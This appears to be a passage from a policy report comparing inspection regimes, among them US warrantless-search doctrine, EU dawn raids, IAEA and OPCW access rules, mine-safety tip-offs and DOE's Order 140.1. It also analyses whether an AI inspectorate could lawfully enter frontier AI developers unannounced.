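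After *Patel*, officers may still arrive unannounced with an *ex parte* warrant. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that if officers reasonably suspect a hotelier will tamper with the register, they may seize it until the challenge is over. An owner is entitled to a hearing before punishment, but not to notice before the visit.

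Courts differ on how narrow the exception is. The Institute for Justice, which litigates against such searches, argues in *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* that lower courts have applied it well beyond the Supreme Court's short list. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that requires licensed animal businesses to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated at all.

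### Dawn raids in the European Union

The European Commission enforces EU competition law partly through unannounced visits, which lawyers call dawn raids. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can issue a formal decision ordering a company to submit to one. Inspectors may then enter the premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. The Commission needs serious grounds for suspecting a breach, so in this report's terms a dawn raid is closer to an investigation than to a routine inspection.

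The Commission's staff can't force entry themselves. If a company resists, the member state must provide help, including police where necessary. Some states require a judge's permission for that, and the Commission can apply for it beforehand as a precaution, much as OSHA gets a warrant before arriving. The national judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the force requested is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is needed. Entering a director's home always requires a court's authorisation.

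The European Commission can penalize obstruction far more heavily than Los Angeles, which threatened hoteliers with a $1,000 fine. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal on a room where inspectors had stored documents overnight. In June 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that an inspection was under way. The Commission had halved that fine, to about 0.15% of turnover, because the company cooperated.

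European companies can challenge an inspection in court mainly after it has taken place. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission*, decided four days before *Patel*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need a court's permission in advance as long as judges could fully review the inspection afterwards. The Court then annulled two of the three inspection decisions because, before the first visit, the Commission had briefed its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the first decision didn't cover. This system helps an inspectorate by letting it enter before it has to defend the inspection in court, but it risks losing the evidence if the court rules against it.

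### Consent that a state gives in advance

International inspectors need a state's consent, and a treaty can collect it years before anyone knows which building they will want to see.

The Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may add to its ordinary nuclear safeguards, gives the IAEA access to places beyond the agreed strategic points, partly so that inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear work. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and ask to see a different building there, the notice can be two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Staff could hide a notebook in two hours, but they probably couldn't remove every trace of uranium from a workshop, and inspectors can wipe surfaces for samples. The protocol also requires states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so inspectors don't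 have to alert the state by applying for a visa before each visit.

If a state refuses entry, the IAEA cannot force its way in. Its governing board can declare the state in breach of its safeguards obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on politics. A state can also withdraw its consent, as Iran did when it stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

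The equivalent for prisons, police cells and other places of detention is the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, which dates from 2002. States that ratify it agree to admit the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a body of 25 independent experts, to any such place. The subcommittee tells a country that it is coming, because delegates need visas and interpreters, but it chooses which places to visit and can arrive at a prison unannounced. It may interview detainees in private. A government can object to a visit to a particular place only temporarily and only on urgent and compelling grounds, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder there.

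The sanction for refusal is publicity, since the UN's Committee against Torture can make a public statement or publish the subcommittee's report. In October 2022 the subcommittee suspended its visit to Australia after authorities in New South Wales and Queensland kept its delegates out of several places, and it later ended the visit. Australia's national government had ratified the protocol, but state governments ran the prisons.

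### Inspection as the price of a market

A country can also leave the foreign door alone and close its own market to whoever keeps that door shut.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, had failed for more than a decade to get full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese authorities treated the audit papers as a matter of sovereignty and secrecy. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required US regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority's position kept the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years. The act put well over a hundred Chinese companies at risk of a trading ban.

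In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete papers without redactions and question the staff involved. More than 30 of its employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether the authorities would keep to it. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its inspectors had reviewed eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. Congress cut the three years to two that month.

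Both governments knew when the inspectors would be in Hong Kong, so these weren't surprise visits. The threat of a trading ban gained the inspectors entry, but they had to negotiate everything else. The threat worked on a government that wanted its companies to keep their American investors, and would have done little against firms that had no plans to raise money in the United States.

A 2012 amendment to American drug law classes a medicine as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in. This applies even if nothing is wrong with the medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, can then seize the medicine at home or stop it at the border, which matters most for foreign plants, because American courts have little power over them. Including delay is clever because stalling is more tempting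 than openly refusing. The FDA's 2014 guidance gives the example of a plant that keeps the inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the documents or people she needs. In the notice model, the time she spends waiting counts as notice.

### Could inspectors walk into an AI developer unannounced?

Suppose Congress creates an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors may enter any office or data centre of a frontier AI developer at any hour, without notice or a warrant, to examine records and equipment and to question staff. A developer that refuses pays a large fine. One developer refuses to let the inspectors in and sues.

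*Certified Safe* (2024) notes that several leading proposals for AI regulation depend on auditors being able to inspect developers' facilities. Legal scholars have written less about whether the Constitution would allow those auditors to enter unannounced. The closest analysis is probably Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), which covers government demands for data from companies that rent out computing power but doesn't apply *Burger* or *Patel*, so the argument has to be built from the cases.

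The first dispute would be over whether AI development is a closely regulated industry. The government's strongest support is a passage in *Donovan v. Dewey*. The Court said that looking only at how long an industry had been regulated would lead to absurd results, because new industries with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections. *Burger* likewise treated the age of the rules as only one consideration. Under *Patel*, a court would consider whether the business poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which is easier to argue about a company whose agents have broken into another company than about a motel. A court might also consider the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is and whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, which are factors the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists in its summary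 of the case on Kansas's animal businesses.

The developer would answer that its industry is hardly regulated. A presidential order of October 2023 led the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers of powerful models, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. The junkyard precedent also helps less than it seems to, because the Court described Burger's trade as a new branch of secondhand dealing, an old business that New York had regulated for many years. AI grew out of software, which has no similar history of regulation.

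If the new statute's own rules can make the industry closely regulated, Congress can lift the warrant requirement from any business by regulating it heavily. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* warns of something like this, arguing that a trial court read the exception too broadly. But mining qualified largely because its safety law was so thorough. A power of entry alone would probably fail this part of the test, but the government would have a respectable chance if the statute also imposed licences, safety standards and mandatory records.

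The government should easily meet *Burger*'s first condition, a substantial interest, but it would be much harder to show that warrantless inspection is necessary. The inspectorate would say that inspectors must arrive unannounced because a developer can stop a training run or delete a log within minutes. That shows a need for surprise, but *Barlow's* and *Patel* both say that an *ex parte* warrant supplies it. To win, the government would have to show that the warrants themselves obstruct inspection, perhaps because inspectors need to visit so often that applying to a judge each time is impractical. Mine inspectors had roughly that argument, but it would not be available to an AI inspectorate that planned two visits a year.

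The statute as drafted also fails the third condition, because "any office at any hour" sets almost no limit. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such searches, reports in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* that a court blocked New York's inspection rules for cannabis businesses because they left officers too much discretion. Congress could fix this by naming the kinds of rooms and records that inspectors may examine, setting a maximum number of visits and choosing the dates by lottery. But it would need a new argument to extend the same power to a permanent feed of data from the developer's machines. The Manhattan Institute's brief in *Thompson v Wilson*, a case about a Maine rule for lobster boats, argues that *Burger* "authorizes warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance". It is unclear which of these a resident inspector would be.

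So the statute would probably fail a court challenge as written, mostly on necessity and discretion. Requiring inspectors to get an *ex parte* warrant would make it much easier to defend, and would give the developer no more warning than before. Under *Patel*, a developer must also be able to challenge a warrantless demand for records before it can be fined for refusing. Inspectors who suspect tampering could ask to have the logs preserved until the challenge is decided, as police may do with a hotel register.

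### Encrypted data, trade secrets and private auditors

Entering a data centre may reveal little, because the building often belongs to a cloud provider rather than the AI developer, and the data on the machines is encrypted. Lu explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer customers ways to process data so that even the provider can't read it. She argues that customers who use these protections can reasonably expect privacy, but that records of computing power used or payments made probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment, because customers share them with the provider in the ordinary course of business. An inspectorate could therefore learn fairly easily that someone ran a very large computing job, and when, but it would need the developer's cooperation or a warrant directed at the developer to learn what the job was for. In Lu's view, ordering the cloud provider to build a way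 round its own encryption would probably also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech.

Using private auditors doesn't clearly avoid the problem. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits, an approach the law firm Akerman describes as designed to avoid constitutional problems. But a private party that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies. Lu draws on cases about online images of child abuse, in which appeals courts have distinguished a duty to report what a company already knows from a duty to search. An auditor who checks documents that the developer has agreed to hand over probably doesn't raise this issue, but one sent in under the law to search at will and without notice looks much more like a government inspector.

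Developers could also challenge inspections on the grounds that they expose trade secrets. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that the AI company xAI challenged a California law on disclosing training data as an uncompensated taking of its property. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law, because the high-level disclosures it required did not threaten any trade secrets, and xAI appealed. An inspector reading training code would see far more than those disclosures reveal, but would not need to publish it. Confidentiality rules like those that bind labour inspectors would presumably weaken the objection.

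### Warrant, licence or consent

Congress could also make inspection a condition of a licence to train or sell frontier models, or the government could simply ask for permission.

| Route | What has to exist beforehand | If the developer refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex parte* warrant | A statute, and a neutral plan or a specific reason for the visit | Contempt of court | A judge must approve each visit and its scope |
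| Licence condition | A licensing law with inspection terms | Suspension or loss of the licence | The regulator may hesitate to use so large a penalty |
| Consent by contract | The developer's agreement | Whatever the contract provides | The developer sets the terms and may withdraw |

Licensing has precedents in other dangerous research. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points to the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. In *See*, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale. In *Biswell*, it upheld warrantless inspections of gun dealers who had accepted a federal licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests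 applying licensing through the supply chain, so that only developers who submit to oversight may accumulate the advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. Belfield also imagines states losing access to those chips if an international agency has not certified their regulation. The Chinese audit case suggests that such pressure can work, at least while the other side badly wants what is being withheld.

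The Fourth Amendment still applies to licensed businesses. Kansas could suspend or revoke the licence of an animal business that refused inspection, but the Tenth Circuit still examined whether warrantless entry was reasonable. Revocation may also be too severe to be a credible threat over a single refused inspection. A regulator will be reluctant to revoke a licence if that would shut down a service with millions of users. Smaller penalties, such as the EU's daily payments or an order to stop a particular training run, would be easier to use.

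Consent avoids nearly all of the constitutional argument, since a valid agreement removes the need for a warrant. Inspections by consent can also begin without legislation. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, noted that the largest American AI companies had signalled their willingness to work with the government on safety. But general willingness isn't binding, and a developer that agrees to visits in a calm year can insist on two weeks' notice the next. A contract that fixes the notice period, the rooms and a penalty for refusal would be much harder to back out of. Consent also has to be voluntary, so a court might not accept an agreement that the government obtained by threatening to cut off a developer's chips.

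These routes work better in combination. Congress could license developers, make inspection a condition of the licence, and require inspectors to carry an *ex parte* warrant whenever they expect a refusal or want to go beyond the agreed rooms. Most visits would then rest on consent, as most OSHA visits do, and the developer's lawyers would know that turning an inspector away would barely delay her, because she would already have a warrant. For that to work, Congress has to define the inspection power clearly. The caterer in *Colonnade* won because the statute punished refusal with a fine, but the agents forced their way in. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that courts now scrutinise agencies more closely than they have in decades and are more likely to uphold rules with a strong source of authority.

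## What inspectors can see and do once on site

A warrant gets the inspector into the varnish factory, but she may need five minutes to reach the filling hall, and the manager can start the fans within a minute, before she gets there. Inspectors need longer at bigger sites. Coal mines are an extreme case, because inspectors report to an office on the surface and the worst hazards may be thousands of feet underground.

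### Warnings sent underground

The US Mine Act, the law at issue in *Donovan v. Dewey*, bans advance notice of inspections. The ban also covers a call made after inspectors reach the mine, because they still have to travel to where people are working. The Press Herald reported in 2010 that a warning could give miners 10 minutes to more than an hour. That is long enough to correct the ventilation or reconnect a disabled methane monitor.

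On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspectorate, interviewed 269 people, reviewed some 88,000 pages of documents, and concluded that staff at the mine regularly tipped off miners about inspections. Dispatchers testified that they had orders to alert the miners underground whenever federal inspectors arrived, and that they would face consequences if they didn't. The crews then fixed or hid whatever they could. The company also changed the ventilation where inspectors planned to go, so they measured air that the miners didn't normally breathe. According to the Department of Labor, three independent reports corroborated these findings.

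The tip-offs don't explain everything, though. The coal dust that carried the blast through the mine had built up over days, weeks and months, and no crew could have cleared it in an hour. In the notice model's terms, $c$ was short for bad ventilation but long for the dust. Some of the hazards were even listed in the examination books that the company had to show inspectors, and it had not corrected them. The warnings probably helped the company hide bad ventilation much more than they helped it hide the dust.

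Hughie Elbert Stover, the mine's head of security, told investigators that company policy prohibited guards from giving advance notice of inspections, but he had told the guards to give it. In October 2011 a federal court found him guilty of making false statements about the warnings, not of giving them. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted conspiring to warn of inspections, falsify record books and alter the ventilation before inspectors got underground. *Latest Massey Guilty Pleas Put Advance Warnings Back in the Spotlight* (2013), a note by the law firm Huddleston Bolen, reports further guilty pleas. After May's testimony, the head of the inspectorate complained that tip-offs still happened too often, and the Department of Labor quoted a warning that the penalties seemed too weak to deter them.

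Inspectors also tried to prevent the calls. Two weeks after the explosion they began tougher inspections at 57 coal mines, but in at least two of them miners still got a warning out. ISHN's *Prior notice of federal inspectors on mine property prohibited stresses MSHA bulletin* describes four other inspections that year in which inspectors took control of the mine's phones. Controlling the phones works better than a penalty because nobody has to prove afterwards what a dispatcher said.

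US nuclear plants have a more precise rule, 10 CFR 50.70, set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them. The text published by GPO (2014), the government's printing office, requires the plant's operator to ensure that its employees and contractors don't announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others on the site unless the inspector asks them to. The wording was the same when CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, checked it in February 2026. Because the rule covers presence as well as arrival, it also bans passing word from room to room as the inspector walks around.

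Neither rule gives inspectors their own means of reaching the work area. *Warning! Mine Commission Finds Employer Gave Advance Notice of Safety Inspection*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a later case from Kentucky in which inspectors came to a mine after an anonymous complaint and asked supervisors for escorts and transport. The dispatcher called underground, and the mine safety commission upheld a violation for advance notice. Most tip-offs probably happen while inspectors wait for transport that only the inspected body can provide.

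### Inspectors who stay

The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, and its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* confirms that they will stay even as the agency cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. The plant provides an office, which the NRC must approve, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. The resident gets "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once she has shown identification and followed the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety.

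Operators and the NRC have disagreed about what "immediate" means. One operator argued that the rule allowed a minor delay in finding an escort, and added that an escort would be ready without delay if the NRC announced the inspection in advance. Inspectors would then have had to give up surprise to get prompt access. Guidance from the NRC's lawyers compared inspectors with employees. If a plant requires reasonable training or an escort for its own new staff, an inspector can hardly object to the same treatment, but the plant can't impose a delay on her that it doesn't impose on them. When the NRC drafted the rule, it also said that it did not want resident inspectors burdened with escorting other NRC staff.

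In the inspection model, resident inspectors can be worth their cost because they check each area more often than visitors would. If a plant has 50 areas and two residents together check four at random each day, each area has an 8% chance of being checked on any given day. That is above the 6.25% at which complying became the better choice in the earlier example. If a visiting team instead toured the whole plant on five random days in a 250-day working year, each area's daily chance would be only 2%. The visitors might also lose the benefit of surprise after the first few rooms, as food inspectors did in Las Vegas casinos.

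A resident can also learn what an ordinary day looks like. At Upper Big Branch she might have noticed that the mine's air changed whenever visitors came, or that a hazard stayed listed in the examination book for weeks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues similarly argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that people working inside an AI company have more context and can more easily follow up something unexpected. These arguments rest on how residence works, and none includes a measurement of how many more problems residents catch than visitors would.

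Charnock and colleagues cite American laws on nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents. Continuous presence has a different role in each. Federal inspectors in a slaughterhouse examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards. The plant can't lawfully run without them, so its owner has a strong reason to let them in. Examiners who work year-round in the largest banks mostly study loans, controls and risks, and the bank operates whether or not they are there, much as a reactor does.

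A resident inspector risks coming to see the plant as its managers do. She eats in their canteen, depends on their explanations and may come to regard an old leak as normal. The clearest measurement of this effect is the 27% gap that Jin and Lee found between new and returning restaurant inspectors in Florida. If a familiar resident's detection rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.63, the check rate needed to make compliance pay would rise from 6.25% to 7.9%, just below the two residents' 8%.

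Rotation is the usual remedy, and the NRC has traditionally limited a resident to seven years at one site. The Florida result suggests that fresh eyes help, but rotation also loses knowledge. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has a seven-year limit, though it applies to employment in the whole organisation. Its Director-General writes in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of technical skills and to pass on knowledge. In November 2024, member states let him rehire former inspectors, and he reports that this noticeably improved the organisation's work.

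Moving a resident to another plant avoids most of that loss, because the inspectorate keeps her expertise and loses only her knowledge of one site. Overlapping postings would preserve some of that site knowledge. But none of this evidence comes from resident inspectors, and it doesn't show how long a posting should last. Resident inspection most likely fails because inspectors grow too familiar with the plant, well before anyone does anything corrupt. Headquarters can't easily detect this, because a captured inspector and an inspector at a well-run plant both report few problems.

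### How a site can hide its secrets without hiding a weapon

Inspectors who can go anywhere may see information unrelated to their investigation, such as a chemical company's valuable recipes or military secrets that a state may lawfully keep from foreigners. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, addresses this in its rules for challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty and the OPCW sends a team to the site. The inspected state can't refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate what the team sees.

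The accuser has to name the site and the suspected breach and provide the information behind its suspicion. The rest runs to a timetable, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out:

| Time from the team's arrival in the country | What the inspected state must do |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | Receive the location of the site (the OPCW sends it) |
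| Within 12 hours | Start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | Accept the requested boundary or propose another |
| Within 36 hours | Bring the team to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | Give access inside the requested boundary |

If the two sides disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site, and then the state's proposal prevails. Its boundary must contain the whole area the accuser asked for, so the state can move the boundary outwards but can't exclude a building from that area. With the minimum notice, a state may have 120 hours between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. At many sites that states have already declared to the OPCW, the limit is about 39 hours, because the team must reach the boundary within a day and the briefing can last no more than three hours.

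While outside the site, inspectors may film the exits, log traffic and take air, soil and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around it. They can inspect departing vehicles, with limits to protect secrets, but they can't search people on their way out or their private cars. A stolen reactor vessel would therefore be hard to get past them, but someone could carry out a laboratory notebook in a coat pocket.

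Suppose the site is a pesticide plant, and the accuser believes that one building makes nerve agent. Before the inspectors go in, staff may remove sensitive papers, log off the computers and cover equipment that would reveal a commercial process. They may also ask that chemical tests show only whether substances on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present. The inspectors then learn whether there is a trace of a listed nerve agent without learning the recipe for the pesticide. However, a test restricted in this way would not detect an unlisted poison.

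Another permitted technique is random selective access, in which the state sets how many buildings the inspectors may enter and the inspectors choose which ones. If they may enter five of 20 buildings and one contains the weapon work, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three contain it, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to about 60%. The state doesn't know which buildings the inspectors will pick, so it can't safely leave evidence in any of them, but it has several days to move it before they choose.

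If a state covers an object or closes a room, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show inspectors by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. Staff might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty also lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, which in the United States include the Fourth Amendment, but the state may not use those rules to conceal a breach. Without the duty to offer other evidence, managed access would let a state end an inquiry by covering the relevant machine, which would give every state a reason to do so.

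As of July 2025, no member state had ever requested a challenge inspection, and inspectors had practised the procedure only in training, according to the OPCW. States have preferred less confrontational steps. In July 2025, Russia asked the OPCW for technical assistance over alleged chemical weapons use in Ukraine, the Russian state agency TASS reported. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used the treaty's clarification procedure, and Russia replied eight days later. France wrote again in May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

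No government has yet requested a challenge inspection, even though OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) describes a growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use. A likely reason is that a challenge has drawbacks for the accuser. It must disclose some of what it knows, and if the inspectors find nothing after five days of preparation, the accused can claim vindication. There are also practical obstacles. As of May 2025, 51 member states hadn't designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 hadn't supplied any information about radio frequencies. But the procedure has so far failed before these obstacles could matter, because no government has been willing to make an accusation.

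### Asking people and reading records

Workers can tell inspectors about earlier events that measurements taken during a visit will not reveal, but they may not come forward. MSHA ran a free, anonymous hotline, and the Mine Act protected miners who reported hazards from dismissal and other retaliation. Yet MSHA received no complaint about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch for about four years before the explosion, even though its own inspectors were recording many violations there.

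Miners later explained that managers had intimidated them. Someone overheard the subsidiary's president threaten to get rid of a whole crew after its foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation. Another foreman was suspended over a delay of an hour or two for safety repairs. Legal protection applies after a worker has lost a job or a shift, and someone then has to establish why. A private conversation can prevent the retaliation altogether if the manager can't work out who talked. Inspectors can interview everyone on a shift, including people with nothing to report, so that a long conversation doesn't single anybody out.

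A worker representative may accompany an NRC inspector, but in areas with proprietary information the representative must be someone the operator has previously authorised to enter, according to FindLaw's *Presence of representatives of licensees and regulated entities, and workers during inspections*. This is reasonable protection for trade secrets, but it also means that the operator's past decisions about access limit who can speak for the workers in the most sensitive areas.

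Interviews become harder once people fear prosecution. After the explosion, several witnesses used their constitutional right to remain silent. Inspectors are more likely to get answers in an ordinary year, which is an argument for holding interviews routinely, not only after accidents. At an AI developer, the model itself can also be a source of evidence, but in the 2026 inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, outside evaluators at OpenAI could not query the model involved.

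Documents let inspectors check a company without relying on employees who may fear dismissal, but the company chooses what goes into them. At the Upper Big Branch mine, the law required the company to list every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners could read. The company also kept production and maintenance books for its own use, and recorded some hazards only there, including the practice of removing water sprays from the coal-cutting machine, where the explosion probably began. MSHA (2012), in its review of its own performance before the disaster, counted these internal reports among the ways the company had concealed violations. When investigators audited the mine's accident records, they found twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported.

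A right to copy records would have uncovered the second set only if inspectors had known to ask for it and had the power to demand it. The labour inspector in the varnish factory has the same problem with the log of fan hours. The legislature has in effect listed the relevant records in advance, and a company that knows the list can keep damaging information in other records.

The rules for chemical weapons inspections leave more to negotiation. Before the team goes in, the state may point out documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors draw up their own plan, but they may collect only facts that bear on the suspected breach and may not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant. These limits protect the site from open-ended searches, but they also make it risky for inspectors to copy a puzzling document whose importance might become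 clear only later.

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has the same access as an employee, so she doesn't need a particular suspicion to enter a room. Charnock and colleagues propose a comparable standard for AI developers. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the company had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. This would put the burden of arguing about a document's relevance on the company, which has already read it.

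Even with that standard, record powers seem most likely to fail when an inspector doesn't know that a record exists, because she can't request it. She can improve her chances by looking for records that the company needs for its own business. Massey's managers needed to know which machines were broken, so the production books listed hazards even when the official book omitted them. In the varnish factory, the electricity bill may be better evidence of how much the fans run than any log the manager keeps for the inspectorate.

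## How inspected bodies restrict access, and how it is restored

Inspectors learn which records exist from routine reports and from attending ordinary meetings, so an inspected body can considerably limit what they find out without refusing them entry. The US Department of Energy did this to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in May 2018, through an internal order addressed only to its own staff and contractors.

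The Board oversees more than 150 facilities at ten sites where the department's contractors build, repair and dismantle nuclear weapons or handle the waste, and it has resident inspectors at five of those sites. It can't fine anybody or shut anything down. Its main tool is a formal recommendation, which the Secretary of Energy must accept or reject in public, and it can also require the Secretary to report to it. Because it has so little enforcement power, the Board is useful mainly when it spots problems early. From 1996 the department had a manual for its staff on how to deal with the Board. The Board and the department had worked on the first version together, and the last version, from 2001, committed the department to full cooperation and ready access.

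### Order 140.1, clause by clause

The Board's statute required the Secretary to provide ready access to whatever "the Board considers necessary" for its work. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compares the statute with Order 140.1, which replaced the manual, and finds that the order left those words out. Staff still had to provide necessary access, but the department now decided what was necessary.

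The order also narrowed whom the Board was meant to protect. The statute referred to "public health and safety" without defining the public, but the order limited the public to people "located beyond the site boundaries". This excluded the workers, who are nearest to any accident. For decades the department had treated worker safety as part of the Board's job. It had mentioned the Board's authority over worker safety in 18 of its 24 annual reports to Congress between 1992 and 2015, and had accepted at least seven recommendations on the subject. One of the department's lawyers disputed that authority in 2012, but the department didn't draft a legal opinion excluding workers until after it had issued the order, and the opinion was still unfinished in August 2020.

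*Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access to Nuke Weapons Sites* (Leone, 2018) reports that Joyce Connery, a Board member, argued at an August 2018 hearing that the Board's oversight shouldn't stop at the site fence, even when the aim is to protect people outside it. She reasoned that a small failure may harm only workers, but a series of them can cause a release beyond the site, so the Board can't judge how well the public is protected if it isn't allowed to examine the earlier layers of defence.

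The order also limited which buildings the Board could inspect. The department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could spread, and the order exempted those in Hazard Category 3, where significant effects would be only local, and everything below it. Chris Roscetti, the Board's technical director, estimated that the order could cut the number of weapons facilities open to the Board by about 70%. One Category 3 building, at Los Alamos, was important to the department's plans for making plutonium weapon cores. That same month the department confirmed that it would raise the amount of plutonium-equivalent material allowed there from just under 40 grams to 400. The Board could still ask how the department had arrived at a building's category, but because the department assigned the categories, it was also deciding which of its own buildings the Board could oversee.

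DOE Order 140.1 let the Department of Energy refuse the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "predecisional" documents, meaning drafts that nobody had approved for release, and keep the Board out of meetings about them. The old manual's rule was more sensible. A manager would warn the Board that a draft was unfinished, then hand it over if the Board still needed it. In *Board Concerns with DOE Order 140.1*, a list of objections sent to the Secretary in September 2018, the Board noted that Congress wanted its views early in a facility's design, before the department made its decision. The Board can't give advice that early if it sees only approved documents. The order also added two more grounds for refusal that weren't in the statute: privacy law and the lack of a reasonable link to the Board's functions.

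Finally, the order required contractors, who ran the plants and make up most of the workforce, to get the department's permission before dealing with Board staff, according to Leone. A later article, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019), describes a requirement to clear communications through headquarters. Contractors at three sites told GAO that it was unclear whether their staff could talk to Board staff without a department official present. A technician worried about a valve is in a similar position to the miners at Upper Big Branch, and would probably speak less freely with a department official in the room.

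### The department's case for the order

The department had genuine complaints. The old manual let the Board accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out the Board's recommendations, a power no statute had granted. In 2015 an outside commission had reported that laboratories sometimes mistook the Board's passing observations for formal recommendations. In April 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the Board had become the de facto regulator of work unrelated to nuclear weapons, because the department kept applying its recommendations far outside the buildings they were meant for. The department wanted to cut costs and to make clear that it alone was the owner and regulator, and that the Board was an adviser.

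These are mostly complaints about how much weight the department gave to the Board's advice. The department could have addressed them by telling its laboratories to stop applying weapons rules to other work. Restricting what the Board could see doesn't address them, because it doesn't make anyone less likely to apply the Board's advice too widely.

The Board formally requested the department's draft order in December 2017 but did not receive it until 26 April 2018, 18 days before the order took effect. The department accepted some of the Board's informal suggestions, but not those on workers or hazard categories.

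The Board held three public hearings. At the first, on 28 August 2018, Dan Brouillette, then deputy secretary of energy, read a statement that the order did not hinder cooperation and left without taking questions. At the second, in November, another senior official argued that the order could not limit the Board's access because it directed the department's staff and not the Board's. The order did leave the Board's legal powers unchanged, but the department's staff control the documents and entry to the facilities, so an order telling them when to refuse still restricts access. At the third, in Albuquerque in February 2019, the Board heard from field office managers and the public.

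The Board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, was calmer than some of his colleagues. He told a House committee in April 2019 that he saw very little direct risk to access, because the Board isn't subject to the department's orders. But he worried that the Board might have to resort to subpoenas, which would slow everything down.

### Two years outside the room at Pantex

Hamilton's view holds up fairly well for access to buildings. The refusals GAO documented concerned meetings and papers, and Roscetti's 70% figure remained an estimate of what the order would permit.

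At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, a group of specialists reviews each operation on a live weapon for safety gaps. They watch demonstrations, hear briefings and then deliberate about which problems to include in the final report. Board staff had long observed these deliberations, most recently in February 2018. In May, the month of the order, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons programme, told the staff they could no longer attend.

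The NNSA argued that specialists speak more freely without outsiders in the room, and noted that its own leaders stayed away for the same reason. It offered the Board a briefing after each session. The argument has some merit, because people do hold back in front of an overseer. But the Board's staff had sat in on such sessions for years, and the department cited no review that their presence had harmed. A briefing also leaves out the concerns that the group discussed and then dropped, which the Board would most want to know about. The Board replied in October 2019 that it couldn't do independent analysis from other people's descriptions, and directed its staff to attend every phase. The NNSA kept refusing until April 2020, when it readmitted the staff as observers on a trial basis and reserved the right to exclude them again.

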